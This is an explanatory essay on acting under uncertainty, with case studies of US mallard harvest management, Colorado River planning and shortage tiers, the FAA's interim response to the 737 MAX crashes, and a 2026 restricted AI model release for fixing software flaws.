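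None of these problems is mathematical. An official who doubles a quota as an experiment has to tell the fishing industry that the agency does not know the right number, and has to keep paying for surveys long after the announcement. Even a legal duty may not be enough to ensure monitoring. California law required an adaptive approach to evaluating the state's marine protected areas, and many people took part in choosing their locations. But Walters, in *New Paper Shows Participatory Adaptive Management Leads to Environmental Learning Outcomes*, saw little commitment to the monitoring that could show which areas did any good. *Adaptive management of biological systems*, a structured review of research across conservation, starts from the view that the method has arguably only rarely improved outcomes for biodiversity.

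Other agencies adopted the name "adaptive management" but left out most of the method. Ruhl and Fischman call the result "a/m-lite" and describe it as closer to improvised contingency planning than to planned learning. The preamble to the US Forest Service's 2008 planning rule praises adaptive management more than twenty times, but the rule itself mentions it only twice, once to define it and once to call it the essence of planning, and never explains how to do it. Another 2008 federal rule, on replacing damaged wetlands, requires each project to have an adaptive management plan but mostly leaves a local engineer to work out the response after something has gone wrong.

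Plans like these let an agency approve a project now and put off the hard part, and courts rejected some of them. Ruhl and Fischman found that judges often liked the idea of adaptive management but were frequently unimpressed by how agencies practised it. Courts upheld large-scale plans more often than small ones. An agency still had to show that its plan met the standards in the law, however well it had designed its procedure for adjusting later. Under the Endangered Species Act, for example, the Fish and Wildlife Service has to judge whether a project is likely to jeopardise a species' survival, and promising to monitor the species and adjust is not a substitute for that judgement. In a later article, *Judging Adaptive Management Practices of U.S. Agencies*, Fischman and Ruhl report that courts overturned some of these practices and insisted on more rigorous analysis.

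An Environmental Defense Fund memorandum on the case law (2018) finds that courts tended to uphold plans that were specific about monitoring and about the thresholds for particular actions. Such thresholds, or triggers, are measurable conditions, set in advance, that lead to a particular action, and the duck table consists entirely of them.

### The defence, and why mallards were a good case

Houck (2010), in *Nature or Nuture*, sets out both sides of the legal argument. Bruce Pardy objects that adaptive management can become whatever an agency wants once the law no longer constrains it. J. B. Ruhl replies that ecosystems are complex and that nobody can write a flawless plan for one in advance. Ruhl (2010), in *It's Time to Learn to Live With Adaptive Management*, argues that there is no real choice but to accept it. Craig and Ruhl (2014), in *Designing Administrative Law for Adaptive Management*,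 want administrative law to change because courts are used to reviewing one final decision on a fixed record, which fits badly with a policy that an agency keeps adjusting.

Ruhl and Fischman think that even the watered-down version can work if agencies commit to real standards, involve the people affected and stop using it to avoid procedure. They also point to what agencies do without adaptive management, citing a National Research Council committee, of which Ruhl was a member. It found that managers in the Klamath River basin in Oregon and California had typically either deferred action or lurched from crisis to crisis by trial and error. This is a fair reply to anyone who compares adaptive management with perfect foresight, but it doesn't answer Pardy's objection, because an agency that is free to adjust can also put off adjusting.

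The mallard programme largely avoids this problem, because the Service has to choose a package every year and the table shows which one its evidence supports. The programme also had other advantages that few share. Gregory, Ohlson and Arvai proposed explicit criteria for where the method fits in *Deconstructing Adaptive Management*, and the Department of the Interior issued its own list in 2007, which includes clear objectives, rival models that managers can test, monitoring good enough to tell the models apart, and an opportunity to use what managers learn. The mallard programme met all of these conditions. The department also asks that the value of reducing uncertainty be high, and for most of the programme's life it may not have been.

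Good measurement was expensive, but it made the estimates much more precise. When the Service had to rely on its models for 2021, the standard error of its mallard estimate was 1.43 million, almost six times that of the 2024 count. With errors that large, the weights would barely have changed.

Mistakes were also small and recoverable. The Service estimated that choosing a liberal season when a restrictive one was right would kill about 6 more of every 100 adult males, and the season in a later year could make up for it. Corrections now take longer because, after a review in 2013, the Service moved its decision to the autumn of the year before the season. The spring 2026 count, for example, affects the 2027–28 season. The Service's simulations suggest that the delay does little harm.

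In June 2026 the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2026) replaced annual federal rulemaking with a memorandum that it will issue every three years, or sooner if its decision tables call for a change. It will still set harvest levels annually, a commitment it repeated in August in *Interior Finalizes Streamlined Process for Migratory Game Bird Hunting Seasons* (2026). But as long as the tables call for no change, the Service will no longer have to issue new regulations each year to keep the season as it is.

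## The Colorado River: choosing steps without agreed forecasts

The duck programme works partly because a count every spring shows which model predicted best. Planners on the Colorado River have to choose among conservation schemes, pipelines and desalination plants whose benefits may take decades to appear, and the planners disagree about how much water the river will carry by then. They cannot wait to find out who is right, so they have used robust decision-making to look for plans that work well under many forecasts.

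The Colorado River supplies nearly 40 million people in seven US states. A 1922 compact promised 7.5 million acre-feet a year to the Upper Basin (Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming) and the same to the Lower Basin (Arizona, California and Nevada). An acre-foot, about 1,230 cubic metres, covers an acre one foot deep. A 1944 treaty promised Mexico another 1.5 million acre-feet a year. These shares total 16.5 million, slightly more than the average natural flow over the past century, which the Bureau of Reclamation's *Colorado River Basin Water Supply and Demand Study Executive Summary* (2012) gives as about 16.4 million. The Bureau, the federal agency that manages the river's main dams, could still meet demand in most years because the Upper Basin did not use its full share and the reservoirs, chiefly Lake Mead and Lake Powell, can hold nearly four years of flow.

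### Testing plans instead of predicting

Researchers at RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, developed robust decision-making for what they call deep uncertainty, in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, how likely different futures are or what their actions would lead to. In the usual approach, analysts predict the future and then look for the plan that suits it best. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, argue that this leads either to deadlock, because people argue about the forecast instead of the plan, or to overconfidence in a plan that fails when the forecast turns out wrong. Their method starts with the plans:

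1. The people involved list their goals, their options, the uncertainties they cannot control and a computer model that connects all of these.
2. Analysts run each plan through hundreds or thousands of possible futures.
3. They search the results for the conditions that separate the futures in which a plan fails from those in which it succeeds.
4. They add steps to deal with those conditions, choose the signs that should set off each step, compare the costs, and run the new plans through the same futures.

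Lempert and colleagues illustrate the method with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in Southern California. The agency's 2005 plan relied on more groundwater and recycled water, but ignored climate change. RAND tested the plan against 200 futures and counted it as failing if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the original estimate. It failed in about 120 of them. The plan failed only when three things happened together: rainfall dropped by 10% or more, less of the rain soaked into the region's aquifers, and climate change reduced imported water more than expected.

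RAND then tested a version in which the agency took the same first steps, but compared supply with demand every five years and acted if the gap passed a set threshold. That change alone cut the failures to about 30. The agency adopted this version with some extra recycling and water storage, which left 25 failures. Most of the improvement came from a promise to check and respond, which costs little at the start. But a real agency might not always keep that promise, as the simulated one did.

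According to RAND, the plan won support even from ratepayers who doubted climate change. RAND is describing its own work, but the claim is plausible because people could see when the old plan would fail without accepting a climate forecast. Analysts have also used the method for flood protection and defence, and critics have since applied it to AI companies' safety policies.

### A regret table

A plan's regret in a particular future is how much worse it does than the best plan for that future. Suppose planners compare three plans over a mild, a middling and a severe future. The costs below are in billions of dollars and include damage from shortages, with regrets in brackets.

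| Plan | Mild | Middling | Severe | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do little | 2 (0) | 10 (0) | 40 (20) | 20 |
| Build everything now | 20 (18) | 20 (10) | 20 (0) | 18 |
| Staged plan | 6 (4) | 12 (2) | 24 (4) | 4 |

The staged plan costs at most 4 more than the cheapest plan in each of the three futures, though it is not the cheapest in any of them. A planner who wants to minimize the maximum regret would choose it, without having to say how likely the severe future is.

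The probabilities still affect whether the staged plan is a good choice. It has the lowest average cost when the severe future's probability is between 20% and 67%, however the remaining probability is split between the other two futures. Below 11%, doing little always costs less on average, which the regret table does not show.

The best plan also depends on the decision rule. A planner who cares only about the worst possible bill would build everything now, because that costs at most 20, while the staged plan might cost 24.

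The same kind of analysis can help planners find no-regret measures. They have the model select measures as needed in each future, then count how often it selects each one. Planners have good reason to start now on measures selected early in nearly every future, while they can prepare those selected only in the driest futures and wait for signs that they are needed. Most measures that pass this test are low-regret rather than no-regret, since even one that is selected often may waste money in the mildest future.

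### What broke the river in 20,000 simulations

The Bureau of Reclamation's *Colorado River Basin Water Supply and Demand Study* (2012) applied the method to the whole river, with help from the seven states and RAND. The Bureau combined four scenarios for the river's flow with six for demand and two for reservoir operations after 2026. Each flow scenario contained more than 100 possible sequences of wet and dry years, so the Bureau ran over 20,000 simulations up to 2060.

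One sign of failure was Lake Mead falling below 1,000 feet above sea level. The table shows how often this happened between 2041 and 2060, both without new measures and with the largest of the four portfolios of measures that the Bureau tested.

| Source of the simulated flows | Years below 1,000 feet, no new measures | With the largest portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| Records of the past century | 7% | 0% |
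| Reconstructed flows over nearly 1,250 years | 9% | 0% |
| A blend of the two | 16% | 2% |
| 112 climate-model projections | 44% | 11% |

The Bureau of Reclamation linked the failures mainly to droughts of eight years or more and to an average flow below 15 million acre-feet at Lees Ferry, a measuring point between the two basins. The historical average there was 15 million, so a future slightly drier than the past could cause serious trouble if it included one long drought. With the portfolios in place, the system could cope with an average flow about 0.5 million acre-feet lower, and with an eight-year drought in which the flow was about 1 million acre-feet a year lower.

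Some measures were useful in most of these futures. The model's portfolios often included urban water conservation almost as soon as it became available, and some included farm conservation and power plants that use less water just as early. Wastewater reuse and desalination of farm drainage near the Salton Sea were added mainly when flows were low. Desalination of brackish water near Yuma and imports from the Missouri River were needed early only in the driest futures. Ocean desalination could usually be postponed, even when flows were low.

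Groves, Fischbach and Bloom (2012), reporting RAND's side of the work in *New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges*, give a slightly different list of consistently effective options: urban conservation, farm conservation and groundwater desalination. Both lists include conservation, which makes it the stronger result.

Even that result depends partly on how the Bureau set up the model. In two of the four portfolios, the Bureau assumed that conservation would begin as soon as possible, to fill an Upper Basin "water bank" held against later shortages. The frequent use of conservation in those two follows from that assumption. But urban conservation also started early in the other two portfolios, where it could have started later.

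For later measures, the Bureau looked for warning signs. In the model, the combination of Lake Mead dropping to 1,040 feet and the river's five-year average flow dropping to 13.35 million acre-feet gave about three years' warning that the lake would fall below 1,000 feet. Waiting for such signs instead of building everything as early as possible cut the annual cost in 2060 by more than 25%.

The Bureau of Reclamation points out that these signs did not show when to start feasibility studies, permits or construction. The Bureau expected Missouri River imports to take about 30 years, so three years' warning would be useless unless most of the preparation was already done. The 25% saving therefore assumes that somebody does this early work, including for projects that may never go ahead.

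### Disputes over the futures and the options

The results also depend on which futures the analysts include. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Colorado River water supply to fall short of demand, study says*, environmental groups thought the Bureau had overestimated population growth and therefore demand. The Bureau's scenarios ranged from about 49 million people in 2060 to more than 76 million. The Bureau conceded that all its scenarios assumed farmland would shrink, although the need for more food could make it grow. That assumption may have led it to underestimate demand.

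Analysts also have to decide how much weight to give each scenario. The Bureau reported that, without new measures, Lake Mead would be below 1,000 feet about 19% of the time, which is the simple average of the four figures in the table above. Giving the climate-model projections half the weight and splitting the rest equally among the other three scenarios would yield 27%, while using only the records of the past century would yield 7%.

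A single forecast has the same weakness to a greater degree. Lempert and colleagues describe a 2007 debate over federal terrorism insurance in which two government bodies expected the programme to cost taxpayers money. Both had assumed that, without it, Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. When RAND varied that payment from nothing to full compensation, the programme saved taxpayers money over most of the range. Testing many futures did not remove the assumption, but it showed how much the result depended on it.

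The list of options can matter just as much. The public and other participants sent the Bureau more than 150 ideas, from which it developed about 30 representative options. Circle of Blue's *Major Federal Study Sets Foundation for Colorado River Basin’s Future* describes the question of which solutions were "practical" as the most disputed section of the study. No portfolio included changes to how the Bureau operates the reservoirs. The Bureau treated the rules after 2026 as an uncertainty, although governments would choose them. It also designed the portfolios to meet some Lower Basin demand above the 7.5 million acre-feet in the compact. So the study was much better at comparing ways to find or save water than ways to share a smaller river.

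In *Tough enough?* (2020), the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad examine the principle behind the method, which is to prefer the plan that does acceptably across the widest range of futures. They call this robust satisficing and doubt that it really avoids probabilities. A planner who prefers a plan because it succeeds in 180 of 200 futures rather than 120 seems to be treating each future as equally likely.

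Mogensen and Thorstad consider the reply that one could count probability estimates instead of futures. If the evidence does not single out one estimate as correct, one can count them without assigning each a chance of being right. They are unsure how persuasive this is, and it does not work for futures, because exactly one future will happen. The problem arises in practice, as with the Bureau's 19%.

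They also object that the method has no suitable track record, because it is fairly new and the plans it supports take decades to play out. Planners therefore have to judge it mostly on theory.

Their most specific criticism is that adding an option nobody using the regret rule would choose can change which of the other options it recommends. Suppose we add a giant pipeline to the regret table above. It would cost 50 in the mild and middling futures but only 4 in the severe one, where its owners could sell water at high prices. The pipeline's own largest regret is 48, so nobody using this rule would build it. But adding it raises the staged plan's regret in the severe future from 4 to 20, while the largest regret from building everything now stays at 18. Building everything now therefore becomes the recommended choice.

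Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed standard for what is acceptable, especially when the aim is to avoid a catastrophe. If the planners accept any cost up to 25, the staged plan passes in all three futures, whether or not the pipeline is on the list. Building everything now also passes, so they would need another reason to choose between the two. The Bureau's 1,000-foot line was a fixed standard, so this criticism does not affect results based on it. Mogensen and Thorstad do not reach a firm verdict on the principle as a whole, and they think other rules, with no pass mark, might be better.

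### The tiers at Lake Mead

While the Bureau was comparing portfolios, the river already had a system of graduated cuts. Under rules adopted in 2007, Arizona and Nevada together lose 333,000 acre-feet a year if the Bureau expects Lake Mead to start the year at or below 1,075 feet. The cut rises to 417,000 below 1,050 feet and 500,000 below 1,025 feet. A 2019 drought plan added reductions starting at 1,090 feet and required California to contribute once the lake dropped to about 1,045 feet. With these additions, cuts at the lowest levels could total 1.1 million acre-feet, about 15% of the Lower Basin's basic share. The Bureau declared the first shortage in August 2021, for 2022.

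The tiers did not end the emergency. In May 2023, the Lower Basin states agreed to conserve another 3 million acre-feet by 2026, and the federal government paid for 2.3 million of it (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

A small cut can slow a reservoir's decline without stopping it. Suppose a lake holds 3 million acre-feet above its danger line and loses 1 million a year. Cutting use by 333,000 a year makes that water last four and a half years instead of three. This is a gain if people use the extra 18 months to arrange larger savings, but otherwise they face much the same crisis a little later.

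There is some evidence that the river's graduated cuts bought time. Users knew in advance who would lose water and at what level, and the states could add to the system in 2019 instead of starting again. The Interior Department's *Biden-Harris Administration Leaves Colorado River Basin On Path to Success* describes a near crisis in 2021 and a federal effort to avert it in the short term, with $7.15 billion for more than 684 projects in the basin states. The administration was praising its own record, and a very snowy winter in 2022–23 also helped. But the reservoirs kept operating, and some of the money paid for lasting improvements.

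The evidence for delay includes the Bureau's own simulations from 2012. In them, Lake Mead was more likely to fall below 1,000 feet if the 2007 rules continued after 2026 than if the Bureau returned to its earlier approach, which protected the lake by imposing much larger shortages on the Lower Basin. Those shortages would have been painful, and Aspen Journalism's *Colorado River experts say some management options don't go far enough* reports that officials do not think returning to that approach would meet current needs. Still, the simulations suggest that the smaller cuts under the 2007 tiers came with more risk later.

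The tiered cuts were also small compared with the likely shortfall. American Rivers' *report confronts tough choices for the future of the Colorado River* (2021) describes modelling in which the Lower Basin must adjust to about 6 million acre-feet a year, 1.5 million less than its basic share. The largest cut under the 2007 rules was a third of that reduction. According to Water Education Colorado, the rules also required the Bureau to release water from Lake Powell regardless of how much the lake had collected that year. These releases could maintain the level of Lake Mead, which determined the cuts, while Lake Powell was falling.

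On balance, the tiers gave the states time, but the states did not use it to agree on permanent cuts. The largest water saving after 2021 was temporary, and the federal government paid for most of it. Doug Kenney, chair of the Colorado River Research Group, wrote in the group's *Dancing with Deadpool* (2025) that "the status quo isn't working".

The federal government went ahead without a deal because most of the old agreements were due to expire in 2026. Cohen (2026), in *From 'draconian' to 'disappointed,' reactions flow in on new fed plan*, reports that the Interior Department published its final environmental review on 31 July, after years of stalled negotiations. One draft option, which the government could impose under its existing powers, would have cut Lower Basin use by 1.48 million acre-feet in most years, starting with the holders of the newest water rights. That is almost three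 times the largest cut in the 2007 tiers, but Western Resource Advocates, a conservation group, thought it was far less than dry conditions would require. Snider (2026), in *Interior advances Colorado River plan with ‘draconian’ cuts for Arizona*, calls the final plan cautious but warns that it could still lead to a legal fight.

On 21 August, the Interior Department (2026) set rules for 2027 and 2028 only, within a ten-year framework that allows a broad range of later rules. Officials can therefore tighten or relax the cuts without a new ten-year plan, but cities and farmers do not yet know what they will face from 2029. *The Colorado River Basin Is Running Out of Water* (Gardner, 2026) attributes the river's decline to overallocation, thinner snowpack and greater evaporation in a warming climate. A wet winter can raise Lake Mead enough for officials to relax the cuts for a year or two,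 but it would not fix any of these causes.

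## The Boeing 737 MAX between its two crashes: an interim measure that failed

The cuts at Lake Mead were too small, but anyone could see that by measuring the lake. In 2018 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) took a partial step against a danger that was much harder to monitor. A Boeing 737 MAX, a new airliner, had crashed in Indonesia after its flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down by mistake. The FAA sent instructions to pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. A second MAX crashed just over four months later, before the new software was ready.

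### Lion Air Flight 610

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed shortly after takeoff from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesian investigators recovered the flight data recorder and shared a first analysis with the FAA on 4 November, according to the FAA (2020). The analysis showed unusual movements of the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail. FAA and Boeing engineers traced these movements to software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's engines are larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward. When the plane is close to a stall, these engines make the control column feel lighter than the rules allow. MCAS compensates by moving the stabilizer to push the nose down.

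MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two sensors for angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. On Flight 610 that sensor was wrong by 21 degrees, so MCAS reacted to a stall that was not happening. The pilots could counter it with a switch on the control wheel, but MCAS could activate again five seconds after they released it. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* counts more than 20 activations before the crash.

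A different crew had flown the aircraft's previous flight with the same faulty sensor. They cut power to the stabilizer's motor and landed safely. The FAA concluded from this that an average crew with no prior warning could diagnose the problem and handle it with existing procedures. But an off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat had told that crew to cut the power. The House committee's source for this is a press report from March 2019, so the FAA may not have known about it in November 2018.

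### A directive instead of a grounding

On 5 November the FAA made a preliminary risk assessment and decided it had to act urgently. It could ground the MAX until Boeing changed the software, or let it fly and tell pilots what to do if MCAS misfired. It chose the second option and on 7 November issued an emergency airworthiness directive, a legally binding order. Crews had to follow a revised version of the checklist for a "runaway" stabilizer if the stabilizer moved by itself and they noticed at least one of nine other signs. The FAA called this an interim action and told Boeing to work on the software.

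The directive could prevent a crash only if pilots recognised the problem and reacted in time. FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond to a runaway stabilizer within four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation and called the result catastrophic. The House committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this test.

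The FAA also made the problem harder to recognise by removing the system's name, MCAS, from its draft. Officials did so because the name did not appear in pilots' manuals and they thought it might cause confusion. Most MAX pilots first learned that MCAS existed after 10 November, when Boeing described it to airlines that had asked for more information. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the committee that a false MCAS activation produces quite different cues from an ordinary runaway stabilizer. She also criticised the FAA for not requiring any training on the system.

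### The case for not grounding in November

Stephen Dickson, who later headed the FAA, told the House committee that the agency had not known the root cause of the Lion Air crash. The investigation was incomplete, since Indonesia's preliminary report of 27 November contained no analysis and was compiled before investigators had recovered the cockpit voice recorder (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2019). But in later written answers Dickson said that the FAA had known after the crash that a faulty sensor had set off MCAS, and that by the time of the directive it had decided to require a design change.

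The FAA's better argument was that pilots could step in when something failed. Ali Bahrami, its head of safety, said the cockpit's design relied on them to do so. Boeing officials told American Airlines pilots much the same on 27 November, describing MCAS and a trained pilot as parts of one system. One crew had coped with such a failure, the checklist already existed, and Boeing expected to finish the new software within weeks.

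A short period of flying under the directive was defensible given what the FAA knew in early November, though not cautious. The FAA was relying on pilots to manage software that its own engineers had not studied closely, and one crew had already failed to do so. Insurance Journal (2020), summarising a timeline by the Transportation Department's inspector general, reports that FAA certification engineers reviewed MCAS in detail only after the Lion Air crash, when some of them first got a full picture of how it worked.

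The argument weakened over the winter. On 17 December Boeing told the FAA that it had made MCAS more powerful during flight testing in 2016 without redoing its analysis of what would happen if the system failed. Boeing maintained that this broke no rules, and a draft FAA review in February reached the same conclusion. That month Bahrami's team described the Lion Air crash to two senior members of Congress as a "one-off".

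The inspector general later found that the FAA's response to the accidents was consistent with its own risk assessment process, HSToday reports. This answers the charge that officials ignored their procedures, but the procedures themselves may have been poor. The House committee's Democratic majority wrote a much harsher report, which the committee's Republicans called partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Most of the facts above come from documents and interviews that the report quotes, so objections to its tone don't affect them.

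### Fifteen projected crashes

On 3 December 2018, FAA staff estimated how many crashes to expect if Boeing never fixed MCAS. They assumed that one crew in 100 would fail to respond correctly to a false activation, and that the fleet would reach 4,800 aircraft. They projected about 15 fatal crashes and more than 2,900 deaths over the fleet's life. The House committee puts that life at 30 years, or roughly one crash every two years. Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) puts it at 45 years, or one crash every three. According to the committee, the projection already allowed for the directive.

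An FAA board in Seattle reviewed the analysis on 11 December, and the MAX kept flying. The agency expected a fix by July 2019. Fifteen crashes spread over decades and thousands of aircraft can look like a small risk over a few months, even though the total sounds like an overwhelming reason to ground an aircraft. If 4,800 aircraft each fly for 30 years, they accumulate 144,000 aircraft-years, so 15.4 crashes (the unrounded figure) is about one per 9,400 aircraft-years. Between the directive and the second crash, the fleet averaged about 320 aircraft and flew for about 108 aircraft-years. On the FAA's assumptions, the chance of a crash in that time was about 1%.

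That figure depends almost entirely on how many crews would fail:

| Crews who fail to respond correctly | Approximate chance of a crash in those four months |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (the FAA's assumption) | 1% |
| 1 in 10 | 11% |
| 1 in 2 | 44% |

With a 45-year life, these chances would be roughly a third lower, but they would still depend just as heavily on the pilots.

The FAA had little evidence for its assumption. If even unwarned crews failed only once in 100 times, there should have been about 99 safe landings for every crash, but the FAA's account mentions only one safe landing. Two flights are too few to establish a failure rate, and pilots who had read the directive would probably do better than those who hadn't. But a written reminder would have had to be remarkably effective to cut the rate from anything near one in two to one in 100. AirlinerWatch (2023) reports that a 2023 review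 by the inspector general's office found that the FAA lacked quantifiable data on human factors and had not updated its guidance on such assessments for more than a decade.

An FAA representative quoted in the Washington Examiner's *'Clear from the beginning'* replied that the agency had known from the start that the aircraft was unsafe, and that these analyses often overstate the danger. The first reply makes the decision to let it keep flying harder to defend. The second may be true in general, but the weak point in this analysis made the danger look smaller. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, said similar analyses of other aircraft had predicted ten or fewer fatal accidents.

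Outsiders could not challenge the assumption at the time because the analysis was not public until the committee released it in December 2019, FlightGlobal reports. An expert panel of the National Academies of Sciences later recommended 13 changes to the method, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA’s faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*, although the FAA declined to discuss the 2018 analysis with the panel. The problem may persist, as AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue* describes a 2026 dispute about a different part of the MAX in which the FAA's own accident investigators said its risk assessments "relied too heavily on human judgement".

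### The second crash and the grounding

On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after taking off from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. As in the first crash, a sensor had failed, and the crew could not manage the stabilizer's movements and the many accompanying warnings.

The next day the FAA told other countries' regulators that it had no data to act on. By 12 March authorities in China, Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Ireland, Malaysia, Mongolia, Oman and Singapore had grounded the MAX anyway, as had airlines in several other countries. That evening the FAA's acting head, Dan Elwell, still saw "no basis to order grounding". AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* reports the inspector general's finding that the FAA waited so that it could get and interpret better data, and that it did not overrule its own staff.

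The data arrived on the 13th. Satellite tracking showed that the two flights had followed similar paths, and a part from the wreckage showed that the wing flaps were up, as they must be for MCAS to operate. Bahrami told Elwell that they needed to ground the fleet, and the FAA did so at 3 p.m.

The other regulators had acted on less evidence, but the second crash alone was a strong reason to doubt the FAA's December figures. Those figures put the chance of another MCAS crash so soon at about 1%, yet a second new MAX had crashed minutes after takeoff. Waiting three days for proof of a link risked a third crash in return for three more days of normal service.

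The FAA lifted the grounding after 20 months, on 18 November 2020, on condition that owners installed new software and tested the sensors on every aircraft. MCAS now compares readings from both sensors and shuts off if they disagree too much. It can act only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and it must leave pilots able to control pitch with the column alone. US airline pilots also had to complete special training.

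The FAA had also abandoned the assumption behind its directive. It now required that safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure.

### A weak step

The directive failed partly because it did little to reduce the danger. It left the software unchanged, so a single faulty sensor could still cause the software to push the nose down repeatedly. It added a reminder of a checklist that pilots were already supposed to know. The directive was much like the weak step in the worked example at the start.

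Boeing also delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between the crashes, bringing the fleet to 387. By March the directive would have needed to cut the risk per aircraft by more than a third just to keep the total risk at its November level. The FAA could have taken stronger steps short of grounding, such as naming MCAS, requiring simulator training, or stopping new aircraft from entering service until the fix was ready. In January 2019 Boeing proposed that pilots should only have to read about the revised MCAS. The FAA had doubts but agreed to evaluate the proposal in simulators on 13 March, which turned out to be the day it grounded the fleet.

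### No trigger for the full measure

Even a weak step can be useful if people know when to replace it, as officials at Pinatubo did. The FAA said it would take further action based on what it learned from the Lion Air investigation, but its account does not specify any finding that would have led it to ground the fleet.

In November, the FAA could easily have written down that it would ground the MAX if Boeing turned out not to have analysed the failure properly, if the fix was late, or if another crew reported a false activation. Boeing's presentation of 17 December would probably have met the first condition. Without such a list, officials could treat each new problem as something for the software fix to solve. After the second crash, they had to decide what would count as enough evidence while other countries were already grounding the aircraft.

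Even a short interim period needs a trigger, because a measure can fail well before any reasonable deadline. In the summer of 2026, a repair to AI test systems failed within days.

### No end date

The FAA also set no firm limit on how long the MAX could fly under the directive. Expectations about the fix changed several times.

| Source of the date | Date for the fix |
|---|---|
| Boeing official, 27 November 2018 | "Maybe six weeks-ish", or early January 2019 |
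| FAA estimate, after the Lion Air crash | July 2019 |
| Boeing's target before the second crash | 12 April 2019 |
| Actual FAA approval | 18 November 2020 |

These dates were forecasts and targets, and the aircraft kept its permission to fly when one of them passed. With a binding end date, that permission would have lapsed unless the FAA renewed it. If the FAA had held Boeing to its six-week estimate, the permission would have lapsed around 8 January, two months before the Ethiopian crash. To extend it, officials would have had to justify more flying just after learning about the gaps in Boeing's analysis. A limit of 12 April would have fallen a month after the crash.

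The grounding had no end date either. In September 2020 the FAA was still following "a thorough process, not a prescribed timeline". An open-ended grounding was much less dangerous than an open-ended interim measure, because a grounded aircraft carries no passengers. The grounding also gave Boeing a stronger reason to finish the fix, since every extra month cost the company and its customers money. While the MAX was flying, a late fix cost Boeing far less, and passengers and crews bore the risk.

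## Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, 2026: restricted release, withdrawal and return

The FAA could ground every American 737 MAX with a single order. A company can withdraw an AI model just as quickly, but only while the model runs on computers the company controls. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, nobody can take the copies back. The main reason to restrict access at first is that a developer can always widen it later but may be unable to narrow it.

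OpenAI restricted GPT-2, a text-writing model, in 2019 because it feared that people would use it for fake news and spam. It published the smallest of four versions in February, larger ones in May and August, and the largest in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The release was graduated, but none of its steps was reversible, since anyone could keep a copy. Waiting was also useful only until outsiders built a similar model, and in August two graduate students published one the same size as the version OpenAI was still withholding.

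### Repairs before release

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. The model could find flaws in software, and write code to exploit them, better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic argued in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that equally capable models would soon spread, perhaps to people who would not use them safely. It gave 11 large partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, early access so that they could repair their own software. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. In June Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would add about 150 more.

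The repairs were close to a no-regret measure, because safer software is worth having even if criminals never get such a model. Withholding the model deprived everyone else of its use but, unlike a pause in training, it did not stop Anthropic from developing stronger models.

The partners quickly found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's update of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months. These fixes are the clearest evidence that a partner used the extra time well. Anthropic's update gave no total for how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed.

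Repairs were much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic itself scanned this software with its models and reported flaws to the maintainers. The May figures below come from Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and the November figures come from Anthropic's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May | 2 November |
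|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

In May, Anthropic could fairly say that it was too early to judge, because many of the reports were recent and software companies conventionally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. By November, the backlog had tripled and this explanation was much weaker. Even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws reported by 22 May, fewer than 40% of those early reports would have had a known patch.

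The time people needed to check flaws and write patches, rather than access to the strongest model, held back most repairs. Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws by November, and outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. Companies that repaired their own code moved faster, patching more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that was already on public sale.

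The backlog probably overstates the danger, because maintainers fix some flaws without announcing it and some of the reports are false alarms. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severely. Garrity also found 202 fixes in Anthropic's detailed ledger, although its dashboard showed 421.

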